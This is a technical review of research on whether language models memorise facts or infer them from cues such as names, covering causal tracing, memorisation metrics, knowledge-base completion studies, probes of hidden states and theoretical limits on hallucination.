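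Comparing real names with similar invented ones avoids having to list every possible cue in a name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) did this with three recent models, measuring how much more often they gave the answer on record for a public figure than for paired invented names. Raw scores can mislead. For example, the models gave the right gender for more than 99.9% of the figures they recognised, but a first name often reveals gender. The invented names must not be too close to real ones, because the models reliably took slightly misspelled names for the real person.

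In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the person but changing the name. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave it as actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Across 13 models, spelling variants changed the outcome least, while aliases and abbreviations changed it more. A failure like this is hard to interpret, because the model may have stored the fact without linking the two names to one person. An answer that stays correct under a very different name is more informative, because the original name was probably not its only source.

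### Differences inside the model

Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing to look for differences between recall and heuristics in the models' internal activity. They added noise to the representation of the subject, which makes the original answer less likely, and restored the noise-free values in one place at a time to see how much of the answer's probability came back.

Exact recall depended most on the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, in the blocks that process each token separately. Earlier research had identified these blocks as where models store facts. For heuristics, no single position was decisive, and the answer seemed to emerge in similar blocks at the end of the prompt.

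In a further experiment, the researchers blocked the end of the prompt from drawing on the subject's tokens. This lowered the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, but caused no such drop for heuristics. Even answers that matched a cue in the subject's name became only slightly less likely, which is odd if the model got them from the name. The researchers leave this for deeper analysis.

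A small classifier trained on the causal-tracing results picked the right scenario out of four in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. That is far above the 25% expected by chance, but not accurate enough to classify individual examples reliably. For GPT-2 XL, for example, it labelled 52 of 250 exact-recall examples as heuristics. The classifier may also partly detect whether the model recognises the name rather than how the model found the answer, because all the heuristics examples had invented subjects and all the recall examples had well-known ones.

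### Comparing an answer with its prior probability

Under the most direct definition, which is counterfactual, a model has memorised a sentence if it would do much worse on that sentence had it not been trained on it. Testing this means training the model again without the sentence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which the model must do better on the sentence than it would at any stage of training without it. Both tests take far too much compute for large models.

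Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a substitute that needs no retraining:

ratio = probability of the continuation after its own prompt ÷ its average probability after random prompts

The denominator of the ratio is the *prior*, which they estimate from 5,000 random passages of training text. A continuation counts as memorised if it is likely enough after its own prompt and the ratio is above a threshold, which they set using text that is easy to predict. They also retrained a small model to compute the counterfactual measure for 50 sentences, and the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with that measure. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences classed as memorised under an earlier definition failed the new test.

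This measure was designed for passages of text and can mislead when applied to facts. After a passage ending in "special prosecutor", the name Leon Jaworski got a ratio of only 3.0, compared with more than 3,000 for some obscure phrases. The model may well have stored the fact that Jaworski was a special prosecutor after reading it in many places, but by this measure his name counts as a common continuation rather than a memory of one passage.

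The opposite error, mistaking a prediction for a memory, is also possible. "Japanese" is much more likely after a question about a person with a Japanese name than after a random passage, so the ratio would be high even if the model had never read about that person. For facts, a better prior would be the probability of the same answer when the question is about invented people with similar names.

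*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a stricter comparison of this kind. It gives the model the first token of the correct answer and checks whether the model can finish it. The controls are the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type and prior probability, so a correct answer gains no advantage from being common.

### Searching the training text

The developers of a few models, including Pythia and OLMo 2, have published the training text, so anyone can search it for a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer, then trains models on the same text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in many languages, such counts strongly predict whether a model will recall a fact.

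Nishida and colleagues found that models also answer more accurately about people and things that their training text mentions often, even after controlling for how often the particular name in the question appears. The remaining correlations were weak, between 0.06 and 0.20, but consistently positive. In the early result for BERT, by contrast, how often the subject was mentioned made no difference.

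Finding both the subject and the answer in a text does not prove that the text states the fact. For example, a sentence about a man from Lyon who moved to Paris contains both his name and "Paris", but does not say he was born there. But *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) found that simple statistics of the training data, such as how often two names occur together, still affect which answer a model gives.

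Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the text may use a nickname or a pronoun, or spread the fact over two sentences. Nishida and colleagues excluded all zero counts from their frequency analysis because the software might have missed mentions. This left 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of fact and name for the Pythia models. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reduces the problem by searching for words near each other instead of in the same sentence, and records a failed search separately from a true zero.

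Most commercial developers keep their training text private. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) used a model's internal activity to estimate how often a subject and an answer had occurred together in its training text, but the estimates were barely better than a simple baseline. For closed models, researchers therefore have to use rough substitutes for these counts, such as a subject's page views or whether Wikipedia covers it.

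### How to test a single relation

The methods work best in combination. Here is how one could test whether an open model predicts people's native languages or remembers them:

1. **Collect the questions.** Choose about 300 real people whose native language is on record, including obscure ones. Write at least five wordings of the question and fix the list of possible answers.
2. **Measure the baselines.** Work out the score for always giving the most common language. Then ask each question with "this person" in place of the name, to see which answers the wording favours.
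3. **Invent a partner for each person.** Give the partner a name of the same origin and make sure that it does not occur in the training text or closely resemble a real person's name.
4. **Ask about both.** Use every wording and take the answer the model gives most often. For each pair, check both answers against the real person's language.
5. **Search the training text for the real people.** Include their other names and read the passages found. Separate people whose native language the text states from people it mentions without stating it, and set aside anyone the search does not find.
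6. **Compare the groups.** Suppose the model is right for 75% of the real people and 55% of their partners. The 55% is what names and wording can achieve, and the other 20 points come from what the model has learned about the real people. If the advantage exists only where the text states the language, it is probably memory. If it is just as large where the search found no such statement, the model is probably inferring the language from other facts. With 300 pairs, a gap of less than about eight points could be chance, and the smaller groups need larger gaps.

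## Which facts about people, places and products can models predict?

In 2023, Wikidata's entries for nearly eight million people did not include their native language. Filling gaps like this automatically is called *knowledge-base completion*. It is a practical test of prediction because incomplete entries are often about obscure people and things, so a model is less likely to have been trained on the missing facts.

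Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) ran a detailed test of this kind on BERT, already an old model at the time, in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*. BERT's scores no longer reflect what models can do, but the differences between relations are still informative.

### A random sample of Wikidata

The LAMA benchmark includes only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and BERT was trained on English Wikipedia. Veseli and colleagues therefore built a larger test set, WD-Known, with 3.9 million facts from the same 41 relations. For each relation, they drew up to 100,000 subjects at random, whether or not Wikipedia covers them.

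They scored BERT by its *recall at 90% precision*. To calculate this, we sort the model's answers by the probability it gave them, from highest to lowest, and go down the list for as long as at least 90% of the answers so far are correct. The recall is the number of correct answers up to that point as a share of all the facts. For example, if there are 1,000 facts and we can go down as far as the 200th answer, with 180 correct, the recall is 18%. A model that is right half the time can still score close to zero if it gives its wrong answers as much probability as its right ones.

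Veseli and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT separately on eight of the relations, training on 80% of the subjects and testing on the other 20%.

| Relation | LAMA | WD-Known | WD-Known after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% | 79% |
| Language spoken | 33% | 26% | 50% |
| Language of a film | 0% | 0.3% | 27% |
| Religion | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Citizenship | 0% | 0% | 23% |
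| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% | 15% |
| Developer | 64% | 4% | 11% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% | not tested |

BERT predicts the native language of random people almost as well as that of people in LAMA, but its score for manufacturers falls from 86% on LAMA's products to 3% on random ones. LAMA's products are easier because many have the manufacturer's name in their own, and others are famous enough to have appeared in BERT's training data.

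Some of the zeros come from the format of the question. BERT completed "Albert Einstein is a ... citizen" with "local", which is grammatical but not a nationality. BERT also has to answer with a single token, so after fine-tuning it gave "Len" for Lenovo until the researchers added whole names to its vocabulary. Fine-tuning therefore improved the results partly by training the model to answer in the right form.

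BERT did worse on relations with many possible answers, so it may have relied partly on common ones. A baseline that always gave the most common answer had an average precision of 18%. Veseli and colleagues contrast this with BERT's precision of over 75%, but the comparison is uneven because the baseline answers every question, while BERT's figure covers only its most confident answers.

### Checking facts that Wikidata lacks

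The researchers then tested BERT on facts missing from Wikidata. For each of seven relations, they sampled 10,000 subjects for which Wikidata had no answer and kept BERT's prediction if its probability was above a threshold. They had set each relation's threshold to give 90% precision on known facts. Paid annotators then looked up 50 of the remaining predictions per relation, 350 in all, on the web and rated each one true, plausible, unknown, implausible or false.

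In the table, accuracy is the share rated true or plausible. The last column multiplies accuracy by the share of predictions above the threshold.

| Relation | Accuracy | Missing facts above the threshold | Subjects in English Wikipedia | Correct answers per 1,000 missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 90% | 28% | 8% | 252 |
| Native language | 82% | 86% | 16% | 705 |
| Language spoken | 82% | 77% | 28% | 631 |
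| Headquarters | 82% | 8% | 26% | 66 |
| Language of a film | 76% | 37% | 32% | 281 |
| Developer | 62% | 2% | 74% | 12 |
| Manufacturer | 22% | 0.8% | 10% | 2 |

BERT's confident predictions were 82% accurate for both native language and headquarters, but they covered 86% of the people and only 8% of the organisations. The native language figure therefore describes how well BERT does for most people. The headquarters it was confident about were probably unusually easy, so the 82% is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other 92% of organisations. For example, BERT correctly placed the broadcaster Universal de Televisión Peru in Lima. The name includes the country, and a national broadcaster is likely to be in the capital.

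The thresholds for accepting BERT's predictions were also unreliable for missing facts about products. A confidence level that gave 90% precision on manufacturers listed in Wikidata gave 22% on missing ones, probably because products without a listed manufacturer are more obscure.

Veseli and colleagues conclude that BERT can generalise surprisingly well on some relations. Only 8% of the people in the citizenship sample had an English Wikipedia article, yet 90% of the predictions were judged correct. Accuracy was lower when BERT predicted who developed a piece of software, even though 74% of those subjects had articles. The researchers argue that BERT must have read who developed the game Pro Cycling Manager 2015 to answer "Cyanide". But Cyanide also made earlier games in the series, so BERT could have predicted even this answer from the game's name.

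### How reliable are the 350 ratings?

With 50 predictions per relation, a measured accuracy of 82% means the true accuracy is probably between about 69% and 90%. That range is too wide to rank citizenship, native language and film language against each other, but BERT clearly did much worse on manufacturers, where the range is 13% to 35%.

Counting "plausible" as true is a more serious problem.

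| Relation | True, with evidence | Plausible | Unknown or implausible | False, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 52% | 38% | 4% | 6% |
| Native language | 48% | 34% | 14% | 4% |
| Language spoken | 46% | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| Headquarters | 34% | 48% | 14% | 4% |
| Language of a film | 56% | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Developer | 50% | 12% | 0% | 38% |
| Manufacturer | 20% | 2% | 6% | 72% |

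An annotator who finds nothing about a person called Marcus Adams will probably think it plausible that he speaks English. BERT may have made the same guess from the name, so the annotator's rating is hardly an independent check. If only answers with evidence counted as true, BERT would score 48% on native language, slightly below developer at 50%.

However, an answer without evidence isn't necessarily wrong, so a fairer comparison leaves out the predictions that the annotators could not settle. Among the rest, BERT was right about 24 of 26 native languages, 26 of 29 citizenships and 17 of 19 headquarters, but only 25 of 44 developers and 10 of 46 manufacturers. BERT still did better on facts about people than on facts about products, at least for subjects that are documented well enough to check.

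The lack of a Wikipedia article is only a rough sign that BERT never saw a fact, because someone without an article can still appear in one about their football club or spouse. An article can also leave out the fact in question. The one about the Canadian football player Marcus Adams, for example, never states his native language.

BERT could fill in many people's native languages correctly. But Veseli and colleagues give the majority baseline only as an average across relations, so we can't tell how much of this success came from cues about individual people.

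Later that year, Veseli tested GPT-3, a model about 500 times the size of BERT, on the same problem in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023). For the 16 relations where GPT-3 did best, people checked the predictions that passed a confidence threshold set for each relation. Precision was above 90% for five relations and above 80% for 11. The study estimates that GPT-3 could add 27 million new statements to Wikidata. Without the thresholds, its precision was too low for this to be useful.

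### Does it matter how well known the subject is?

A model that relies on memory should do worse on obscure subjects, but a cue in a name works just as well for an unknown person as for a celebrity. So if a model's accuracy on a relation hardly depends on how well known the subject is, the model may be predicting the answers rather than recalling them.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on 16 Wikidata relations, to compare how well models answer questions about popular and obscure subjects. It measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models of the time. The best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Model size made little difference for obscure subjects, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%.

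Mallen and colleagues show the scores for each relation as charts, so only the pattern is available:

- **Country.** Accuracy was high, and it showed no trend with popularity in any of the three models that they examined more closely.
- **Sport.** Accuracy was also relatively high, and only weakly related to popularity.
- **Director, author and occupation.** Accuracy was fairly low, and in the larger models it rose clearly with popularity. The link was strongest for directors.

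They suggest two reasons why some relations are easy to predict even for obscure subjects. Names can contain clues, and some answers, such as red for a colour, are so common that a model can repeat them every time. Either could explain a flat line on the popularity chart.

GPT-3's mistakes fit this pattern. It placed Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, in France. The name is a strong but misleading cue. It also named Sachin Kundalkar as the director of the Serbian film The White Suit, which Lazar Ristovski directed. An English title offers almost no clue to a film's director, so the model could only recall the answer or make one up.

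Some later papers classify relations in advance by how easy their answers are to guess. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a relation as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and many subjects share them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses this classification and finds that only four of the 24 relations in the EntityQuestions benchmark are both hard to guess and have answers precise enough to mark: manufacturer, record label, author and spouse.

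This is a sensible first filter, but it ignores clues in the subjects' names. It classes manufacturers as hard to guess, yet we have seen that even a word-counting classifier can get many of them right from product names. It also classes professions as easier because some are very common, but models did poorly on the occupations of obscure people in PopQA.

### Nationality, with a newer model

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested one of these relations on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model received only a person's name in Latin letters and had to choose among 99 nationalities.

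| Method | Correct nationality |
|---|---|
| Always the same answer | about 1% |
| Simple classifier trained on letter sequences in 60,000 names | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to check its first answer | 77.6% |

The majority baseline is low because Inoshita capped each nationality at 800 names. Spelling alone predicts almost half of the nationalities, far more than guessing the most common one would. GPT-4.1-mini's further lead of 28 points is harder to interpret. Inoshita attributes it to the model's knowledge of names and cultures, but the names belong to real people, and the model may have read about some of them. A comparison with invented names would help to separate these explanations.

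The model mistook Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan, for an Indian, and Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, for a Frenchman. Names are a limited cue to citizenship because, as in these cases, they can reflect ancestry or a colonial language, which often don't match it.

When GPT-4.1-mini got the nationality wrong, it still got the region right in 43% of cases (788 of 1,831), compared with 41% for XLM-RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on the same training names. These counts hardly support Inoshita's claim that the language model's errors tend to be near misses, with the right region but the wrong country. Inoshita cites a much larger gap, 86% against 67%, but those figures include the answers with the correct nationality.

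Different models also tend to score well on the same relations. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested 49 open models on 50 Wikidata relations, with 100 possible answers to each question. The scores of different model families across the relations correlated at above 0.6. However, the test does not separate facts that models have stored from those they can guess.

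### When the model chooses the facts

Researchers have also asked large models to list whatever facts they can. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), they asked GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about everyone and everything mentioned in the answers, and so on. This produced 100 million claims about 6.1 million subjects. An automatic check of a sample of 1,000 claims against web pages found 75.5% true.

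In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), accuracy by subject area was highest for locations (75.7%) and people (74.2%), and lowest for business (68.9%) and sports (67.5%). These differences are much smaller than the differences in BERT's accuracy between relations. One likely reason is that the model chose which facts to give and could leave out those for which it had no answer.

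As the questioning gradually moved to more obscure subjects, fewer of which were in Wikidata, accuracy did not fall. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model knows about obscure subjects too. Prediction could also explain the steady accuracy. The most frequent relations in the collection include location, occupation, country, nationality and language, several of which are easy to infer from a name. If the model gives more of these facts about obscure subjects, its accuracy could stay the same even if it remembers less about them. Comparing the mix of relations for famous and obscure subjects would test this.

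A successor, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), contains 38 million facts. Human checkers rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 as true. The model probably could not have reached this figure by guessing common answers. To test an automatic judge, *Beyond Questions* (2026) swapped answers between subjects within the same relation, so each answer was as common as before but was paired with a different subject. The judge accepted 2.2% of the swapped facts. Those facts came from Wikipedia, not GPTKB, but the result suggests that randomly assigned answers are rarely right.

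Large differences reappear when researchers fix the relations in advance. *REAP* (2026) describes a system for a knowledge-base completion competition, built on Mistral-24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters.

| Relation | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.95 |
| Area | 0.77 |
| Stock exchange on which a company trades | 0.73 |
| City of death | 0.53 |
| Winners of an award | 0.37 |
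| Capacity | 0.23 |

A high score here can reflect memorisation rather than prediction. Many texts state which countries border each other, so Mistral-24B has most likely memorised the answers. It is more likely to be predicting a company's stock exchange, because there are few exchanges and companies often list in their home country. The score for capacity is low, as expected for an exact number that few texts mention.

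### Estimating company finances from hidden states

Exact numbers are hard to predict, but a model may still get their approximate size right. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) studied this with 1,986 companies listed in the US and several sets of regional statistics. It compared two ways of getting a figure from Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The first was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The second was to estimate the figure from the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model as it processes a prompt. The researchers did this with a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each of 4,096 such numbers by a weight and adds the results. They fitted the weights on 80% of the companies and tested the probe on the rest.

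They scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the companies in exactly the right order and around 0 if the order is random.

| Company figure | Model's written answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Market capitalisation | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Return on assets | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Return on equity | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio | −0.03 | 0.61 |
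| Price-earnings ratio | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Debt-to-equity ratio | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |

A company's size is much easier to estimate than its debt ratio or its ratio of market value to book value. Even a score of 0.93 doesn't mean the estimates are accurate, since a method can rank companies almost perfectly and still be wrong about each one's assets by a wide margin. Similarly, in the Chinese company records, a firm's line of business indicated roughly how much capital it had, but often not the exact amount.

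Llama may have seen the test companies' figures, because they are public, even though the probe had not. The regional results give some idea of when memory matters. For the population of US counties, the written answers were often exactly right and scored slightly higher than the probe (0.90 against 0.87), which suggests that Llama remembered the figures. For the number of businesses per 100,000 people, the written answers were almost useless (0.03), while the probe reached 0.68. Few texts state that number for a given county, so the probe was probably using Llama's general knowledge of the county. The probe could not have relied on state averages learned in training, because the test counties were always in other states.

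For most figures about companies, a prompt containing just the company's name worked about as well as one that asked for the figure. The model therefore had the useful information once it had read the name, before any question about assets or profits. This information could include the company's industry, its age and how often it appears in the news.

Unlike the written answers, the probe learns from correct figures for other companies, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Fifty examples were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly every variable. Putting five examples in the prompt did not help the model as much. In a separate test, a reasoning model was not consistently more accurate than the ordinary model it was based on, although its median answer was 1,767 tokens long and the ordinary model's was eight.

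Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states could help fill gaps in a statistical table. They deleted some values and filled them in with standard methods, which estimate a missing value from the other columns. Adding a compressed version of the hidden states as extra columns reduced the average error for US counties by 14%.

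## Why are some types of fact predictable and others not?

Different models tend to do well on the same relations, which suggests that much of the difference in predictability comes from the relations themselves and from how far the available cues narrow down the answer.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let x stand for all the cues a model has about a subject, such as the region and the line of business in a company's name. Subjects with the same x can still have different answers. If 80% of them share one answer, a model with nothing else to go on can do no better than to give that answer every time, and it will be right 80% of the time. Averaging over all values of x gives the highest accuracy that any predictor can expect:

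ceiling = sum over all x of p(x) × largest p(answer | x)

Here p(x) is the share of subjects with cues x, and p(answer | x) is the share of those subjects that have a particular answer. A larger model or better training can bring accuracy closer to this ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.

If we ignore x, the formula gives the majority baseline. Generalisation can therefore add at most the difference between the formula's value with x and this baseline.

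Suppose that 70% of company names contain a region, and that the region indicates the correct registration authority 95% of the time. For the other 30% of companies, the best guess is right only 5% of the time. The ceiling is then:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%

The table compares this with three other relations. All the figures are invented.

| Relation | Majority baseline | Cues | Ceiling | Possible gain |
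|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | 5% | A region in 70% of names, right 95% of the time | 68% | 63 points |
| Native language | 60% | Half of all names indicate the language, right 90% of the time; the best guess for the rest is right 80% of the time | 85% | 25 points |
| Company status | 90% open | A word in 20% of names that raises the chance of being closed from 10% to 40% | 90% | 0 points |
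| Legal representative | 0.01% | None | 0.01% | 0 points |

If there are no cues and all answers are equally common, the ceiling on accuracy is chance, which is 0.1% for a relation with 1,000 possible answers. The number of answers matters much less when there is a strong cue. For example, the ceiling for registration authorities would still be 68% even if there were hundreds of them.

A skewed answer distribution raises both the ceiling and the majority baseline. Company status has the highest ceiling in the table, but names don't help a model predict it more accurately. In the status example, companies with that word in their names are four times as likely as average to be closed. But "open" is still the best answer for all of them, so using the word would improve the model's probabilities and lower its test loss without improving its accuracy.

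The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a model only has to give a range for a company's registered capital, as Lu and colleagues suggest, it can score much higher than if it has to give the exact amount.

We can't calculate the ceiling for a real relation without knowing the true probabilities, but any predictor's score on held-out facts is a lower limit for it, apart from sampling error. The word-counting classifier of Zhong and colleagues got 62.0% of manufacturers right, so the ceiling for those products was at least about 62%. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have had too few examples to learn the cues. For instance, if only one company in the training data is named after a certain village, a model has little evidence of where other companies in that village register.

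### Facts without cues

A model that hasn't stored an arbitrary fact can only guess it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a pretrained model will make false statements about such facts.

The argument builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Turing's estimate is that about 20% (200/1,000) of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the text never gave. The intuition is that if many people appear only once, many similar people probably narrowly missed being included.

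A model that predicts this kind of text well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. But it cannot separate the true new statements from the false ones. For every correct birthday there are 364 wrong ones, so nearly all the new birthdays it generates will be false.

This assumes the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance.

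Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", which does not count as an error. In their version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely options and independently of all other questions. The *singleton rate*, s, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

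error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most about s + 13/√N, so with enough data the limit can hardly be raised.

For birthdays, E is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million training examples, the error rate must be at least 18.0%, and the best algorithm has an error rate of at most 20.1%. With one million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%, so the theorem gives a much weaker bound for small datasets.

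The number of facts that occur once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it, so the limit applies even to a model that has memorised all of its training data. Such a model would have memorised the facts that occur once too, so these are not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Its assumption of calibration is the easiest to break. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements it favours could reduce its training loss by rescaling those probabilities. Later training may make calibration worse. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its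 accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The theorem is therefore about models that have only been through pretraining.

The theorem's most important assumption for predicting unseen facts is that answers are random and independent. The theorem therefore does not apply to native languages or registration authorities, where cues help predict the answer. Suppose 20% of the questions are about companies the model has never seen, and it answers 68% of these correctly. If it has memorised the rest, its overall error rate is about 6%, far below the singleton rate.

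Even a model that has learned the cues perfectly can fall below the highest accuracy they allow if it samples its answers. Suppose the cues make one answer 70% likely and another 30% likely. A model that always gives the more likely answer is right 70% of the time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

A more general theorem by Kalai and colleagues allows for cues. It uses a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model classifies a statement as true if it assigns that statement enough probability. When each question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated, its error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test. Without cues, a model that has not seen the facts does little better than chance on the test, so nearly all its generated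 answers are wrong. Cues make the classification easier and so lower this minimum error rate. But we cannot use the theorem to work out in advance which relations are predictable, because we would have to measure how well a model classifies statements for each one.

Facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120523, are at the other extreme. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong.

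*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests the link between facts that occur once in the training data and false statements. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models that predict each word from the one before, using 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of training records that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the false share to rise more slowly because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found the same positive relationship when they fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies.

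Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately making a model less calibrated. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training, T5-Small generated about 40% fewer false statements, with no loss of accuracy on direct questions. Repetition probably makes the model favour facts it has learned well over uncertain ones. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns did not test whether repetition makes models worse at learning general rules. If it does, it could reduce false statements about arbitrary facts but worsen predictions where cues exist.

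### Learning rules and exceptions together

Most real relations have both regularities and exceptions. For example, nearly all companies in a region may register with the same authority, but a model can only get the exceptions right by memorising them. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when a single network can both learn the regularities and memorise the exceptions.

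In their model, each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed rule sets most of the labels by multiplying each number by a hidden weight, adding up the results and taking the sign. The remaining labels, a fraction ε of the total, are set by coin toss, and nothing marks them as random. One test checks whether the network reproduces the random labels it was trained on, and the other checks whether it applies the rule to new examples.

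A linear classifier, which has the same form as the rule, can't do well at both applying the rule and memorising the random labels. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the random labels wrong. Farné and colleagues analysed wide networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the last layer learns. With enough width, these networks can memorise every random label and still apply the rule well. When 10% of the labels are random and there are about 2.2 training examples for each number in the input, the best possible method gets 20.1% of new examples wrong. The best of these networks trained with squared error gets 20.8% wrong while memorising every random label.

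A network needs the right balance between two parts of its response to learn a rule and also memorise exceptions: a linear part, which can express the rule, and a nonlinear part, which can store the exceptions. *Regularisation*, a penalty on large weights during training, affects how much the network memorises.

- **Linear part too strong.** The network needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, but the penalty makes it forget some of the random labels.
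- **Nonlinear part too strong.** The network memorises everything but applies the rule less accurately.
- **Balanced.** With almost no penalty, the network memorises every label and applies the rule as well as any network of this type trained with squared error.

The right balance depends on the share of random labels:

linear strength ÷ nonlinear strength = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 10% random labels, the linear and nonlinear parts should be about equally strong. With 50%, the nonlinear part should be 2.3 times as strong as the linear part. For hinge loss, another common training objective, no balance is exactly optimal for both tasks.

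However, these networks learn the rule slowly. Halving their error on new examples eventually takes about four times as much data, while the best possible method needs only twice as much. Whether any network can learn that fast and still memorise the random labels is an open question.

Farné and colleagues also trained networks on 6,144 photographs, to label cats +1 and dogs −1 and to memorise random labels for 1,228 cars. With random, fixed features, the version that was best at telling cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. A four-layer network that learned its own features got every car label right when its score on cats and dogs was highest. Learning features can therefore remove much of the conflict between generalising and memorising, although the experiment does not show that the extra layers are the reason.

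The photographs are an easier case than the theoretical model in one respect, because a network can distinguish cars from cats and treat them separately, much as a language model can treat registration numbers differently from legal forms. In the theoretical model, the random examples look just like the others, as exceptions within a relation often do. Neither setting involves a language model, and both have only two possible answers.

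*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of language models by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an arbitrary 13-digit registration number, which contains about 43 bits, would take up the capacity of about 12 parameters. A rule that links a region to its registration authority can cover thousands of companies with a similar amount of capacity.

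When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to replace memorised details with general patterns. But a model may be able to use cues before it is full. The largest model in the company study could answer for unseen companies, although the 4.3 million facts it had memorised probably filled only a small part of its capacity. Even at 50 bits each, those facts would take up 215 million bits of a capacity of roughly 1.8 billion.

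### What models learn first

Regularities are also easier to learn early in training because they recur more often than individual facts. During one pass through a company table, a model processes each registration number once but may process the same link between a region and an authority thousands of times. Lu and colleagues found that their models could memorise almost no facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes.

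Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the order of learning in detail. They trained a small language model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. No attribute could be derived from another. The model learned in three phases:

1. It quickly learned how common each answer was overall, for example what share of people worked for each employer.
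2. Its performance then stopped improving. It was doing as well as a model can without knowing anything about individuals. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. Finally, it began to learn which answer belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns (which earlier words it draws on) that connect a person's name to their attributes. A new model given the attention patterns from after the plateau learned individual facts without a plateau. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data also shortened the plateau. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, including an intermediate stage in which the model hallucinates.

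With real names, we might expect another phase between the first and the last, in which the model learns what is typical of groups, such as people with Italian names. A group has many members, so the model sees far more evidence about it than about any one person. The biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used had no such groups, so we cannot confirm this from their results.

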